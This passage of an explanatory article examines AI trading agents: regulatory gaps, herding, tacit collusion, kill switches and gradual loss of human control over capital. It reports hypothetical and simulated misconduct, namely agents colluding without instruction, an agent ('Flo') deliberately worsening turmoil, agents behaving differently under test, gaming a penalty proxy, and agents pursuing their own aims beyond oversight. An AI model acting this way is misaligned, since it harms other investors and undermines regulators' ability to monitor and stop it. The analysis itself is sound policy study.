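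The largest gap concerns AI developers. The letter notes that AI companies have operated largely outside securities regulation, even though their systems now make or enable investment decisions. The broker says it only executes orders, and the developer says it only sold a general-purpose model. If both positions hold, an agent can have as much freedom as a professional manager while no firm has a manager's duties.

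Foster and Sherman also urged the SEC to return to the problems behind a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to deal with cases in which their software put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Agents could create the same conflict, because many brokers earn more when customers trade more. A built-in agent that favored trading slightly too often would increase such a broker's revenue, even if nobody had designed it to do so.

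elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no public reply by 13 August, two weeks after the deadline. This is one blogger's search, but in mid-November Finder's guide still mentioned only the deadline. The signatories were in the House minority and could not compel an answer by themselves.

In general remarks on AI, Atkins described the SEC's task as technology-neutral and said that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", according to JD Supra's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*. This suggests that he would apply existing rules to fraud that involves an agent. That wouldn't help the saver with the $1,500 loss, because her loss came from a mistake, not fraud, and existing rules don't clearly make anyone else responsible for it.

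The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, took a firmer position in May 2024. It said firms using AI in services for retail investors remain responsible under MiFID II, and their management answers for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. A European broker would therefore find it hard to blame a model built into its own service. But ESMA wrote this before brokers opened accounts to customers' own agents, and a broker could argue that it isn't the one using the AI.

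### Access to professional tools

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, says the company is delivering tools that used to be "reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". Semafor agreed that agents let individuals compete more closely with institutions. They are partly right, since someone who can't write code can now describe a rule in plain English and have an agent test it on past prices and run it while she is at work. The built-in agents also come with temporary free access to specialist data providers.

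But institutions have safeguards as well as software. A customer who asks an agent to test 20 rules and then uses the best one has none of Man Group's safeguards against false discoveries.

Some customers value agents because they remove emotion from trading. Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader, told the Wall Street Journal that his agent was like a version of himself without emotions. An agent could well help someone who tends to sell in a panic, provided she leaves it alone, but she can still disconnect it on the worst day of the year. Semafor raised concerns about inexperienced investors who panic when markets dip.

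The customers in the Journal's article reported good results. Colin Edsman, a hairdresser and stay-at-home father, has three Claude agents and says they are beating most of the accounts he runs himself. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor and content creator, says an agent helped him turn $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months. One of his options trades returned more than 500%, so putting $1,000 into it would have been enough to produce the whole gain.

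These are anecdotes about short periods, and people who have lost money are less likely to volunteer for an interview. The DXRG fleets are a better guide to how ordinary users' agents perform because they included the accounts that lost money, which were the majority. The Journal also cites a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, in which researchers asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models favoured concentrated portfolios, highly valued shares and companies that were often in the news. Their strategies did not appear to do better than passive benchmarks.

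Running an agent can also cost a lot relative to a small account. Robinhood's executives told Roberts that the cost of most transactions would be negligible, which is plausible for a single order. In DXRG's tests with recorded situations, one decision by Claude Fable 5 cost about 49 cents. At that price, an agent that made one decision each morning would cost about $120 a year, or 2.5% of a $5,000 account. One that made a decision every five minutes while the market was open would cost about $9,600 a year, nearly twice the account's value. Cheaper models greatly reduce the cost, and Robinhood's set-up may use less text, but a customer whose agent makes such frequent decisions for a small account needs very high returns to cover the cost.

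A good strategy can stop working when many customers use it. Ahrens's agent looks for unusually large options trades, which probably come from institutions, and copies the most promising ones. Suppose a contract costs $1.00 before anyone copies such a trade and is worth $1.10 on average afterwards. The first agent to buy might pay $1.02 and make eight cents. If hundreds of agents read the same data and try to buy, the price may reach $1.10 before most of them can, and the late ones will make nothing, even before fees. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader who now studies AI in finance, called agents "a real breakthrough" for individuals but warned that the agents could crowd into similar positions because they search the same public data.

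## Markets in which many AI agents trade

Investors have good reason to pick the most capable model for their agents, connect it to the best data and let it act quickly. If thousands of them do this, their agents may all try to sell the same shares in the same minute, and every seller gets a poor price. Portfolio insurers did this to one another in 1987, as did market-neutral funds in 2007, with much simpler programs.

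AI agents could also harm a market by learning not to compete with each other. Prices would then behave as if the agents had formed a cartel, even though nobody had agreed to anything.

### Herding

Suppose 20 funds own shares in the same company, and other investors will buy $50 million of those shares for every 1% that the price falls. After some bad news, one fund's agent sells $10 million. The price falls 0.2%, so the fund receives on average 0.1% less than the starting price and loses $10,000. If all 20 agents read the news in the same way and each sell $10 million at the same time, the price falls 4% and each fund loses about $200,000. About $190,000 of each fund's loss comes from the other 19 funds' selling, so no fund can avoid it by trading more carefully.

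The first round of selling can also cause a second. If every mandate requires the agent to sell another $10 million after a 3% fall, the price ends up 8% lower, even if the news justified a fall of only 1%. With more varied agents, perhaps five of the 20 would have sold in the first hour. The price would have fallen 1%, too little to trigger anyone's limit, and the other funds would have had time to judge whether the shares were now cheap.

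Agents can be quite different from each other and still herd. Suppose each of N agents has a probability p of selling in a given hour, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ. The number of agents that sell then has a standard deviation of

√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

If 1,000 agents each have a 10% probability of selling in a given hour, an average of 100 sell each hour. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is about 9.5, so an hour with 119 sellers is unusual. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions (ρ) is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 95, and 290 sellers is roughly as unusual as 119 would be with independent decisions. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to spot by comparing two agents' trades.

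Agents could behave alike because their models are similar. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Robinhood's built-in agent, for example, offers customers three models from two companies. Agents could also behave alike because they share a harness. One harness in the Agent Market Arena test produced identical results with five different models, so a regulator who counted only models could overestimate how much the agents differ.

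In DXRG's first fleet, 1,544 of the 3,505 vaults bought the same token within an hour, which is the clearest case of herding among real agents. They all used the same model, had the same harness and saw the same prices, so it is unclear which of these mattered most.

Agents that share a model don't always make the same trades, though. Their owners have different goals and holdings, and the models' answers are partly random. Claude and the Qwen models often chose differently when DXRG repeated a situation. This inconsistency is a flaw in an adviser, but it makes agents less likely to rush to buy or sell at once.

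Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), expects this variety to shrink. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) assumed that firms would remove most of the randomness from their trading models after training. He accepted that AI traders could be as diverse as human ones if they used different data and planned over different periods. But his "intuition" was that firms would eventually agree on the best set-up and have no financial reason to back another. New models might therefore make markets more diverse at first and less so later.

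He had seen something similar as a young trader. He was hired in the mid-1990s as a physicist with no experience of finance, when banks and funds were copying the quantitative methods of the hedge fund LTCM. As more money went into the same trades, each trade earned less, so funds needed more leverage to keep up their returns. LTCM almost collapsed after Russia's financial crisis in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

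The history supports Hall's point that success attracts imitators, but it also shows that people can herd without AI. Large funds have some protection from herding because they often trade on data that others don't have. Ordinary customers' agents mostly search the same public information, but they control little money so far. By autumn 2026, all the trades by Robinhood's outside agents were together worth less than half as much as the single sell order at the centre of the 2010 flash crash.

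### Collusion without an agreement

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied the second danger in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024). They simulated a market with a few informed traders, who knew what an asset was worth before the price reflected it. These traders were programs that used reinforcement learning, trying different orders, tracking what each one earned, and gradually favouring the most profitable. Other participants traded at random, and a market maker set the price. The informed traders could not send each other messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

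Even so, in some versions of this market the programs earned almost as much as a full cartel would have, Hall reports.

An example with two traders shows why holding back can be profitable. A share trades at $100, but both traders know it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy together raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit for each |
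|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
| One holds back, one does not | 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both traders earn more if each holds back and buys 3,000 shares, but each is tempted to buy 4,500 while the other buys 3,000. If they meet only once, they can be expected to compete. If they meet repeatedly, with fresh news each time, a trader who sees the price reach $107.50 instead of $106 can respond by buying 4,000 shares in each of the next few rounds. The trader who bought 4,500 gains $2,250 once but then earns $2,000 less per round than if both had held back, so two such rounds outweigh the gain.

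This is a price-trigger strategy, and the simulated traders learned such strategies when there was little random trading, or noise. The strategy works only if traders can tell why the price moved. If random orders often push the price up or down by $5, traders can't tell what caused an extra $1.50 change.

In noisy markets the programs reached high profits in another way, by learning to trade too cautiously. In the example, a program might try buying 4,000 shares just as random orders push the price to $115, and lose $12,000. If it gives that one result too much weight, it may stop placing large orders and never learn that they are profitable on average. When every trader makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would in competition.

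Better learning methods could therefore have opposite effects in the two kinds of market. A program that is less easily misled by one bad result should compete harder in a noisy market, but in a quiet one it might become better at noticing and punishing a rival.

Other investors pay for the extra profit. When both traders compete, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the share's true value. When they hold back, it moves only half of the way, so anyone who sells to them gets $106 instead of $108. In the full simulations, too, prices contained less information, and the market became less liquid. US competition law would be of limited help because it mainly punishes agreements, and these programs never made one.

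Much of this may not apply to the agents now trading. Reinforcement learners usually need a very large number of rounds to settle on a strategy, while real markets keep changing and attract new competitors whenever profits are high. A customer's agent with $5,000 can't move the price of a large company's shares, so it has nothing to gain from holding back. The danger is greater among a few big firms that trade the same assets every day. But Hall cited a survey by the Dutch markets regulator which found that firms trading with their own money mostly used simple statistical models, though most of them thought reinforcement learning was promising.

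The agents in customers' accounts are language models, which don't learn by trying millions of orders, but they may still collude. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market for goods. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. It is harder to tell whether a rival has stopped colluding in share trading, because traders see only a price that many people have influenced, while the simulated sellers could see each other's prices exactly.

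### The Bank of England's assessments, 2024 to 2026

Hall's 2024 speech was a thought experiment about the future. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and had not seen the problems he described occur in the market. One of the two AI traders he imagined, "Val", looks for shares whose price differs from their true value. Traders like Val would make prices more accurate in normal times but might fail together in conditions their training had not covered.

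The second, "Flo", predicts what other traders are about to do. Hall worried that Flo might learn that turmoil is profitable and deliberately make it worse, for example by selling cheap shares because it predicts that others will sell them too. Nobody would notice this tendency on ordinary days. Human traders have the same incentive, and rules against market abuse exist partly to restrain them.

In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* by Les Commons of the news agency MNI. He said the Bank's job was to monitor the growth of AI and check whether it had overlooked something. If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved.

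In January 2026 members of that committee criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed in a letter published in April, saying it was already running simulations and scenario analysis, with a focus on herding.

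Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further at a central bankers' conference in June. In *Agents of change* (2026), she said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly". She added that existing rules had not been designed for autonomous agents, and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) described this as the first signal that the Bank saw a need for special AI regulation, though Breeden said only that better arrangements for governance and accountability "may be needed".

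Her evidence about trading firms came from a review of practice by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. Such a review is better suited to describing large firms than to finding small funds such as Phasic, which said its AI had been adjusting holdings by itself since 2025. Breeden is right about the human in the loop, since nobody can properly review every order from an agent that trades around the clock. This is compatible with Hall's demand for human oversight. He wanted managers to set limits and be able to stop the system, which they can do without approving each trade.

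In October 2026 the Bank and the FCA published a survey of AI use that gives a rough idea of how much freedom firms allow their agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered every question. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives these results for the 105 firms.

| How the firm uses agents | Share of firms |
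|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The broad autonomy category therefore contains about two firms. The survey covers all kinds of financial business, so an agent that acts within restrictions may be answering customers' questions or sorting documents. The firms that took part may also differ from the rest of the industry.

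Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In a speech on 16 November, Barr raised similar concerns about herd-like behaviour and self-learning algorithms that might manipulate markets (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

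The FPC published its own assessment on 26 November. It still considered the use of agents in systemically important parts of finance limited, but wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority. According to Business Quarter, it also accepted that markets could suffer even if every agent did what its owner intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents "illustrated the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics".

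The Bank's assessments since 2024 have all described firms as cautious and agents as doing little important trading. Its expectations for the future have changed more. In 2024 Hall was asking whether AI traders of this kind were possible in theory, and two years later his colleagues were discussing how to stop them in an emergency.

### Rules for individual firms

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, began a consultation on responsible AI adoption. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) describes the consultation as a call for financial institutions to create safeguards against AI-related risks. The FSB proposed 12 practices in areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management.

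Such practices could well have helped Knight Capital, which had poor testing and no clear plan for an emergency. They are less useful against herding. All 20 funds in the earlier example could test their agents, supervise them closely and record every decision, and the price would still fall 8%. Each fund would need to know how similar its agent was to the other 19, and it has no way of finding out, whereas regulators can ask all 20 funds.

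### Simulated markets

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, started a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study these group effects. According to the BIS's one-page outline, *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, and how the agents respond to limits over time. They will also examine behaviour under stress and test ways of influencing it. The BIS has promised a working prototype and a report but has not published any results.

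A simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time, which they can't do in a real crash. They could run 100 agents on the same model, give them bad news and record how far the price falls, then repeat the test with five models, or with one model and five sets of instructions. If the fall shrank only when the instructions varied, a rule requiring firms to use different models would be a waste of effort.

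The results will depend on how well the simulated buyers resemble real ones. The 8% fall in the earlier example follows from the assumption that buyers take $50 million of shares for each 1% drop, but real buyers often withdraw in a panic. Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, a problem Breeden mentions for AI models generally.

### Public goals in an agent's objective

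Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include the aims of public policy. An ordinary trading agent tries to maximise its owner's profit, perhaps with a penalty for risk. A regulator could require a further term, so that the agent maximises

profit − κ × harm to others

where κ sets how much weight the harm receives. In the herding example, each fund's sale costs the other funds about $190,000 in total. An agent that counted this cost in full would sell only if waiting were likely to cost its owner even more, and otherwise would sell less or spread its sales over a longer time.

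The harm is hard to measure. During a sell-off, nobody knows how many others are about to sell, so the agent would need a substitute measure, such as the fall in price over the past ten minutes. Hall pointed out that a trained system pursues whatever measure it is given, which may drift from what people wanted. An agent penalized for selling after a fall could learn to sell at the first sign of trouble, before the penalty applies. Language models pose a further problem because their owners usually state goals in words, and DXRG's fleets followed such instructions unevenly.

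If only one fund adopted the extra term, it would also lose money to the others, because its agent would wait while theirs sold. Its clients might reasonably question this. The term would have to apply to everyone, and regulators would need a way to check that each agent included it.

Hall's more modest proposal is to train trading models on the regulators' rule book, drawing on Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written constitution. Firms would have to repeat the training so that the model did not forget the rules, and test whether it complied even when a violation would go undetected. This might prevent an agent from spoofing, or restrain one like Flo. It would not reduce ordinary herding, because selling shares after bad news breaks no rule.

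### Market-wide kill switches

Breeden's third proposal was a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing circuit breakers respond to prices and stop trading for everyone. A switch aimed at AI could stop trading by agents alone, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, so brokers would have to label those orders, including ones from outside agents that customers connect themselves.

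Such a switch removes buyers as well as sellers. Suppose agents would sell $200 million of shares and buy $120 million in the next ten minutes. Stopping them removes $80 million of net selling, which supports the price. But if they would sell $100 million and buy $150 million, stopping them removes $50 million of net buying, and with the demand in the earlier example the price falls by a further 1%. Agents that supply liquidity all day may be buying when frightened people are selling. Stopping them then would remove buyers when they are most needed, much as the market lost many automated traders in May 2010.

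Closing the whole market avoids this imbalance, because nobody can sell either. It also traps investors who need cash, and they may sell assets in markets that are still open. People who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts at the start of January 2016. Investors rushed to sell as prices approached the threshold, the halts closed the market early on two days, and China suspended them within a week.

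Speed is another obstacle. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that experts convened by the Bank and the FCA discussed whether agents might act too fast for kill switches and other traditional forms of oversight to work. A committee that had to meet before using a kill switch would probably be too late. Software could trigger the switch in a fraction of a second, but people would have to choose the threshold in advance, and a false alarm would close a healthy market.

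Breeden spoke of limiting trading as well as stopping it, and a limit seems the better first step. If each agent in the herding example could sell at most $1 million every half hour, the first $200 million of sales would take about five hours instead of a minute. Agents could keep buying throughout, and people would have time to find out whether the news justified the selling. The limit would have to apply to all of an owner's accounts combined, or a fund could split its holdings among ten agents and sell as fast as before.

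## Whether delegation would cost people control of capital

AI agents could end up deciding what most of the world's capital funds, even if they trade for decades without causing a crash. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy this way, through many handovers that each make sense at the time. This could happen without any AI seeking power or any group of agents conspiring.

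Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that the economy mostly serves people because it needs them as workers and customers. They put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and payments for labour at about 60%. People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, for instance by boycotting a company or going on strike. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence without planning it, because a company that ignores what people want loses customers and staff. If AI does more of the work and makes more of the purchases, companies depend less on people and this influence weakens.

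Applied to investment, the argument is that AI comes to make better and faster decisions than people about where money should go. Firms that check those decisions closely earn less than firms that don't, and lose clients as a result. As people see automation coming, they stop paying to train others for the work, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". In the end people still own shares and pensions, and may be richer than before, but they have little say in which companies or power stations their money funds.

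Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe an absolute version, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford some necessities.

### Owning capital, choosing its uses and taking the choice back

The saver with $100,000 owns her money if the gains and losses are hers. She chooses how it is used if she has real influence over what it buys. She can take that choice back if she can afford to dismiss whoever makes it and find a replacement.

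People can lose one form of control over their capital and keep others. A typical member of a company pension scheme owns her savings but has never picked an investment, and she usually can't withdraw the money before a certain age. Savers were in this position long before AI, so anyone who argues that delegating to AI would reduce people's control needs to explain why handing the choice to machines would be worse than handing it to fund managers.

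Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in general, a system that relies on people's labour and thinking can't stray too far from what people want. In a fund, that would mean that analysts and managers live in the society their decisions affect, and can object, resign or talk to a journalist. This has been a weak check in finance, where firms pay people for returns, and Kulveit and colleagues note that markets have supported many exchanges people now find repugnant. But replacing these people with a program that follows its mandate to the letter would remove even this weak check.

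### How much firms have handed over

Only 2% of firms in the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA gave agents broad autonomy. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The most common agents help staff with office work or write code.

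The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also reported a figure of 2%, but that was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decision-making, whereas the 2026 figure was a share of firms. If 100 firms had 50 systems each and two firms each had one broadly autonomous agent, that would be 2% of firms but 0.04% of systems. The two figures therefore don't show whether autonomy grew or shrank between the surveys.

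Counting firms also gives a small insurer the same weight as a global bank. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the top ten respondents had 43% of all the AI systems and 62% of the most important ones. But large firms seem cautious too. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that don't let AI decide trades by itself. This seems to conflict with Bridgewater's description of a fund in which AI leads the investment decision, unless a person still approves what the AI proposes.

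Surveys elsewhere give lower figures for the use of agents than the 80% in the British one. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that 30% of the institutions surveyed by Hong Kong's securities regulator in July and August 2026 used agents, and another 25% were running trials. The survey covered 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates, and some of the uses related to trading. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites a figure of 52% from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The spread from 30% to 80% probably reflects who answered and what they counted as an agent more than real differences between places.

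The disempowerment argument is about the share of capital that machines allocate without human approval. None of these surveys measures that share, but their results indicate that it is very likely small.

### Which decisions suit delegation

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) reviews research and company statements from 2023 to October 2026 and arranges the results in a matrix that sorts decisions by how serious and reversible they are, and by how well someone can check them independently.

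| | Hard to check | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or hard to reverse | People decide; AI finds and organises information | AI may recommend or prepare an action; a person signs off |
| Minor or easy to reverse | AI assists; people check its output before using it | Software acts by itself within limits, with monitoring and a way to undo mistakes |

Execution belongs at the bottom right, which fits its early automation. The split between shares and bonds belongs at the top left, because a mistake is costly and may take decades to show. Yet robo-advisers have been setting that split since 2010 without a person approving each client's portfolio. This is possible because staff can easily check that the software has assigned the portfolio its rules require, though it is still hard to check whether the rules are good. Firms can therefore make a decision look suitable for delegation by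 checking only that the software followed its rules.

An owner can also lower the stakes of a decision by limiting the money involved, as brokerages do with separate accounts for agents. This protects each owner but doesn't limit the total that agents control. If every saver let an agent run 5% of her money, no one would be risking much, but agents would be deciding how to invest 5% of all savings.

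Sisodia presents the matrix as a way to organise evidence and gives no thresholds for testing it. The review concludes that financial institutions are moving towards constrained autonomy. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* similarly forecasts "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working within processes that people run. That forecast comes from a theoretical framework. The paper's only data analysis examines how markets reacted to announcements about AI agents' capabilities, so it doesn't test the forecast.

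The 2026 surveys fit both predictions. They are weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a longer process. Caution would count against their argument if it lasted after unsupervised agents started to earn more.

### Whether close oversight is a handicap

Some evidence suggests that oversight slows firms down. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings that the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that cautious risk departments could delay the use of AI, though they disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. Several thought it would become unworkable to approve a model by understanding how it turns inputs into outputs. They preferred to test the whole system, monitor it and set limits on its results.

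But slower adoption loses a firm clients only if the unsupervised agents are better investors. So far they mostly aren't. Most models lost money in the public trading contests, and Bridgewater's AIA fund trails the fund its people run. Better models could change this, so it matters how much a firm would then lose by keeping oversight.

How much an investor loses by waiting for a person's approval depends on how quickly the opportunity disappears. If a purchase should earn an extra 6% over three years, or about 750 trading days, and the gain builds up evenly, waiting one day gives up 0.008 percentage points. If a trade's advantage shrinks evenly to nothing over an hour, a ten-minute wait loses about a sixth of it. Requiring approval is therefore the biggest competitive disadvantage in fast trading, which mostly moves existing shares from one owner to another. Decisions about which companies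 should get capital for years can be delayed a good deal without losing much. A fund that makes thousands of such decisions would still need many people to review them, and their salaries may be a bigger disadvantage than the delay.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to favour AI because the law regulates human workers heavily and AI hardly at all. This argument fits finance poorly. According to Legal 500, UK regulators stated in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems. If every firm in a market has the same duty, a firm doesn't lose business to competitors by being careful.

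The duty need not involve approving each trade, though. Hong Kong's regulator said it would not require a person to approve every action, and that controls should match a system's powers and potential impact. Money can also move to countries with looser rules, or into self-directed accounts in which no firm has a manager's duties.

### How fast machine-run capital could grow

Suppose unsupervised agents do earn more. Let s be the share of all capital they run at the start, a their yearly return and b the return on everything else. If nobody moves money between the two groups, the agents' share reaches half after

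t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + a)/(1 + b))

years. The result is the same if owners spend part of their returns, provided both groups spend the same fraction of their capital. The table assumes that everyone else earns 5%.

| Agents' yearly return | Years to half, starting from 1% | Years to half, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 485 | 232 |
| 7% | 244 | 116 |
| 10% | 99 | 47 |
| 15% | 51 | 24 |

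Even 1% is a generous starting point, because asset managers worldwide look after well over $100 trillion, and 1% of that is more than 200 times the size of Bridgewater's AIA fund. An advantage of two percentage points a year would be remarkable for an investor that large, and it would still take about 244 years.

Owners can move money to AI agents much faster than returns compound. If agents start with 1% of capital and earn no more than anyone else, but owners move 5% of the remaining money to them each year, the agents hold half after a little over 13 years. At 2% a year, it takes about 34 years. Bridgewater's fund grew mainly in this way. It opened with almost $2 billion, which would have grown to about $2.6 billion by autumn 2026 at the strategy's average return so far. The fund actually reached just over $4.5 billion, so about three-quarters of its growth came from new money.

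Rapid displacement therefore requires owners to choose it, and many seem reluctant. Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control* describes an August 2026 survey of 4,050 people in nine European markets. Of these, 57% trusted what chat-based assistants produce and 44% would let AI compare options for them, but only 6% would let it open a savings account from start to finish. Signicat, which commissioned the survey, sells identity checks and fraud prevention, so it benefits from worries about AI acting in people's names. People also often adopt services they once told pollsters they would refuse. Despite these caveats, the gap between 57% and 6% is too large to dismiss.

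### Limits on a better investor's growth

The economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green showed in 2004 why money that flows to a skilled manager tends to use up her advantage. Suppose a fund's ideas beat the market by four percentage points a year before fees, and its fee is one point. Because its trades move prices, each $1 billion it manages lowers its return by half a point. With $1 billion, its clients beat the market by 2.5 points a year after the fee. New clients keep arriving until the fund has $6 billion, when that gain reaches zero.

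The model partly supports Kulveit and colleagues, because in it money moves quickly to whoever invests better. But the flow stops once a fund reaches a size that depends on the number and quality of its ideas. If many AI funds find the same ideas, they share the limited amount of money that can be profitably invested in those ideas.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a related argument in 1980 that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn anything by gathering it, so nobody would pay to do so. Prices must therefore stay wrong enough to reward informed traders, and somebody has to take the other side of their trades.

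If AI agents with 1% of capital earn 7% and everyone else earns 5%, the average return on all capital is 5.02%. If that average doesn't change and the agents still earn 7% once they have half the capital, everyone else earns 3.04%. If the agents had 90% and still earned 7%, everyone else would lose 12.8% a year. Long before then, the losing investors would switch to index funds and stop trading against the agents. The agents' advantage could last only if AI also raised the average return, for example by directing money to companies that use it more productively.

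These limits apply to beating other investors, but a manager can also attract money by charging low fees. Index funds offer no advantage over the market, yet according to the research firm Morningstar, passive funds overtook actively managed ones in the United States around the start of 2024. This took nearly half a century from the opening of Vanguard's first index fund. An AI manager with average returns could spread the same way if it cost far less than a team of analysts. AI managers seem more likely to gain a large share of capital through low fees than through superior returns, and how quickly they did so would depend more on savers' habits than on the quality of the models.

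### The owner's income and the right to dismiss

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response written as rough notes, accepts that people may stop earning wages but finds the argument about the economy unconvincing. It argues that people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. Competition wouldn't force owners to give up their property either, because an owner could compete by letting AI make as much money for her as possible, with no oversight.

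This reply is strong on ownership, but most of the objection about choice still holds. An owner who exercises no oversight collects the income but has no influence over what her money pays for. According to the reply, handing over that choice can still be good, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that truly shared her aims might choose better uses for the money than she would. The disagreement therefore depends on whether her agent shares her aims, including those she never wrote into the mandate. An agent told to earn as much as possible is a poor test of this, because she probably cares about more than the return.

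The response also predicts that power will concentrate in the hands of a few people rather than leave human hands altogether. Capital ownership is very unequal, so an economy that pays owners and not workers would leave many people with little. For someone without savings, it makes little practical difference whether machines or a few thousand rich families choose what gets built.

The response also offers a version of the threat that its writer finds more plausible. In this version, about 20 AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people gradually accept agents that sometimes pursue their own aims. Careful investors have to use the same flawed agents to keep their share of wealth. The writer guesses that losing control after solving the technical problem of alignment (getting AI to pursue its users' aims) is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or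 a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though nobody has a good way to calculate such odds.

Its remaining objection is that a gradual process leaves time to react. Taking control back can be fairly easy for one investor. Without selling anything, she can tell the firm that holds her shares to take orders from someone else instead of the agent. Authorities have a more drastic option. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, notes that agents rely on existing payment networks, so cutting off their access could work as a "de facto 'kill switch'". This would be easiest while agents run little money. If they ran half of all pensions, cutting them off would leave those pensions without a manager, so the authorities would hesitate.

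### Formal and real authority

The right to dismiss an agent helps an owner only if they can tell when to use it. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority often approves whatever a better-informed subordinate suggests.

In a simple version of their model, the owner finds out which investment is best for her with probability E, and the agent finds out which one it prefers with probability e. If she knows, she decides. If only the agent knows, she accepts its proposal, and if neither knows, nothing happens. The agent therefore makes the decision in practice with probability

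(1 − E)e

If the agent's choice also suits her with probability α, and a suitable investment is worth 1 to her, her expected benefit is

E + (1 − E)eα

The table uses e = 0.9.

| Owner's chance of knowing (E) | Agent decides in practice | Her benefit if α = 0.9 | Her benefit if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Studying harder gains her only about 0.06 when the agent usually wants what she wants, compared with about 0.17 when it shares her aims half the time. The smaller gain may not be worth her time, so it can be sensible to let a trustworthy agent have real authority. But to make that choice she has to know α, how often the agent shares her aims, and the usual way to learn it is to check the agent's work.

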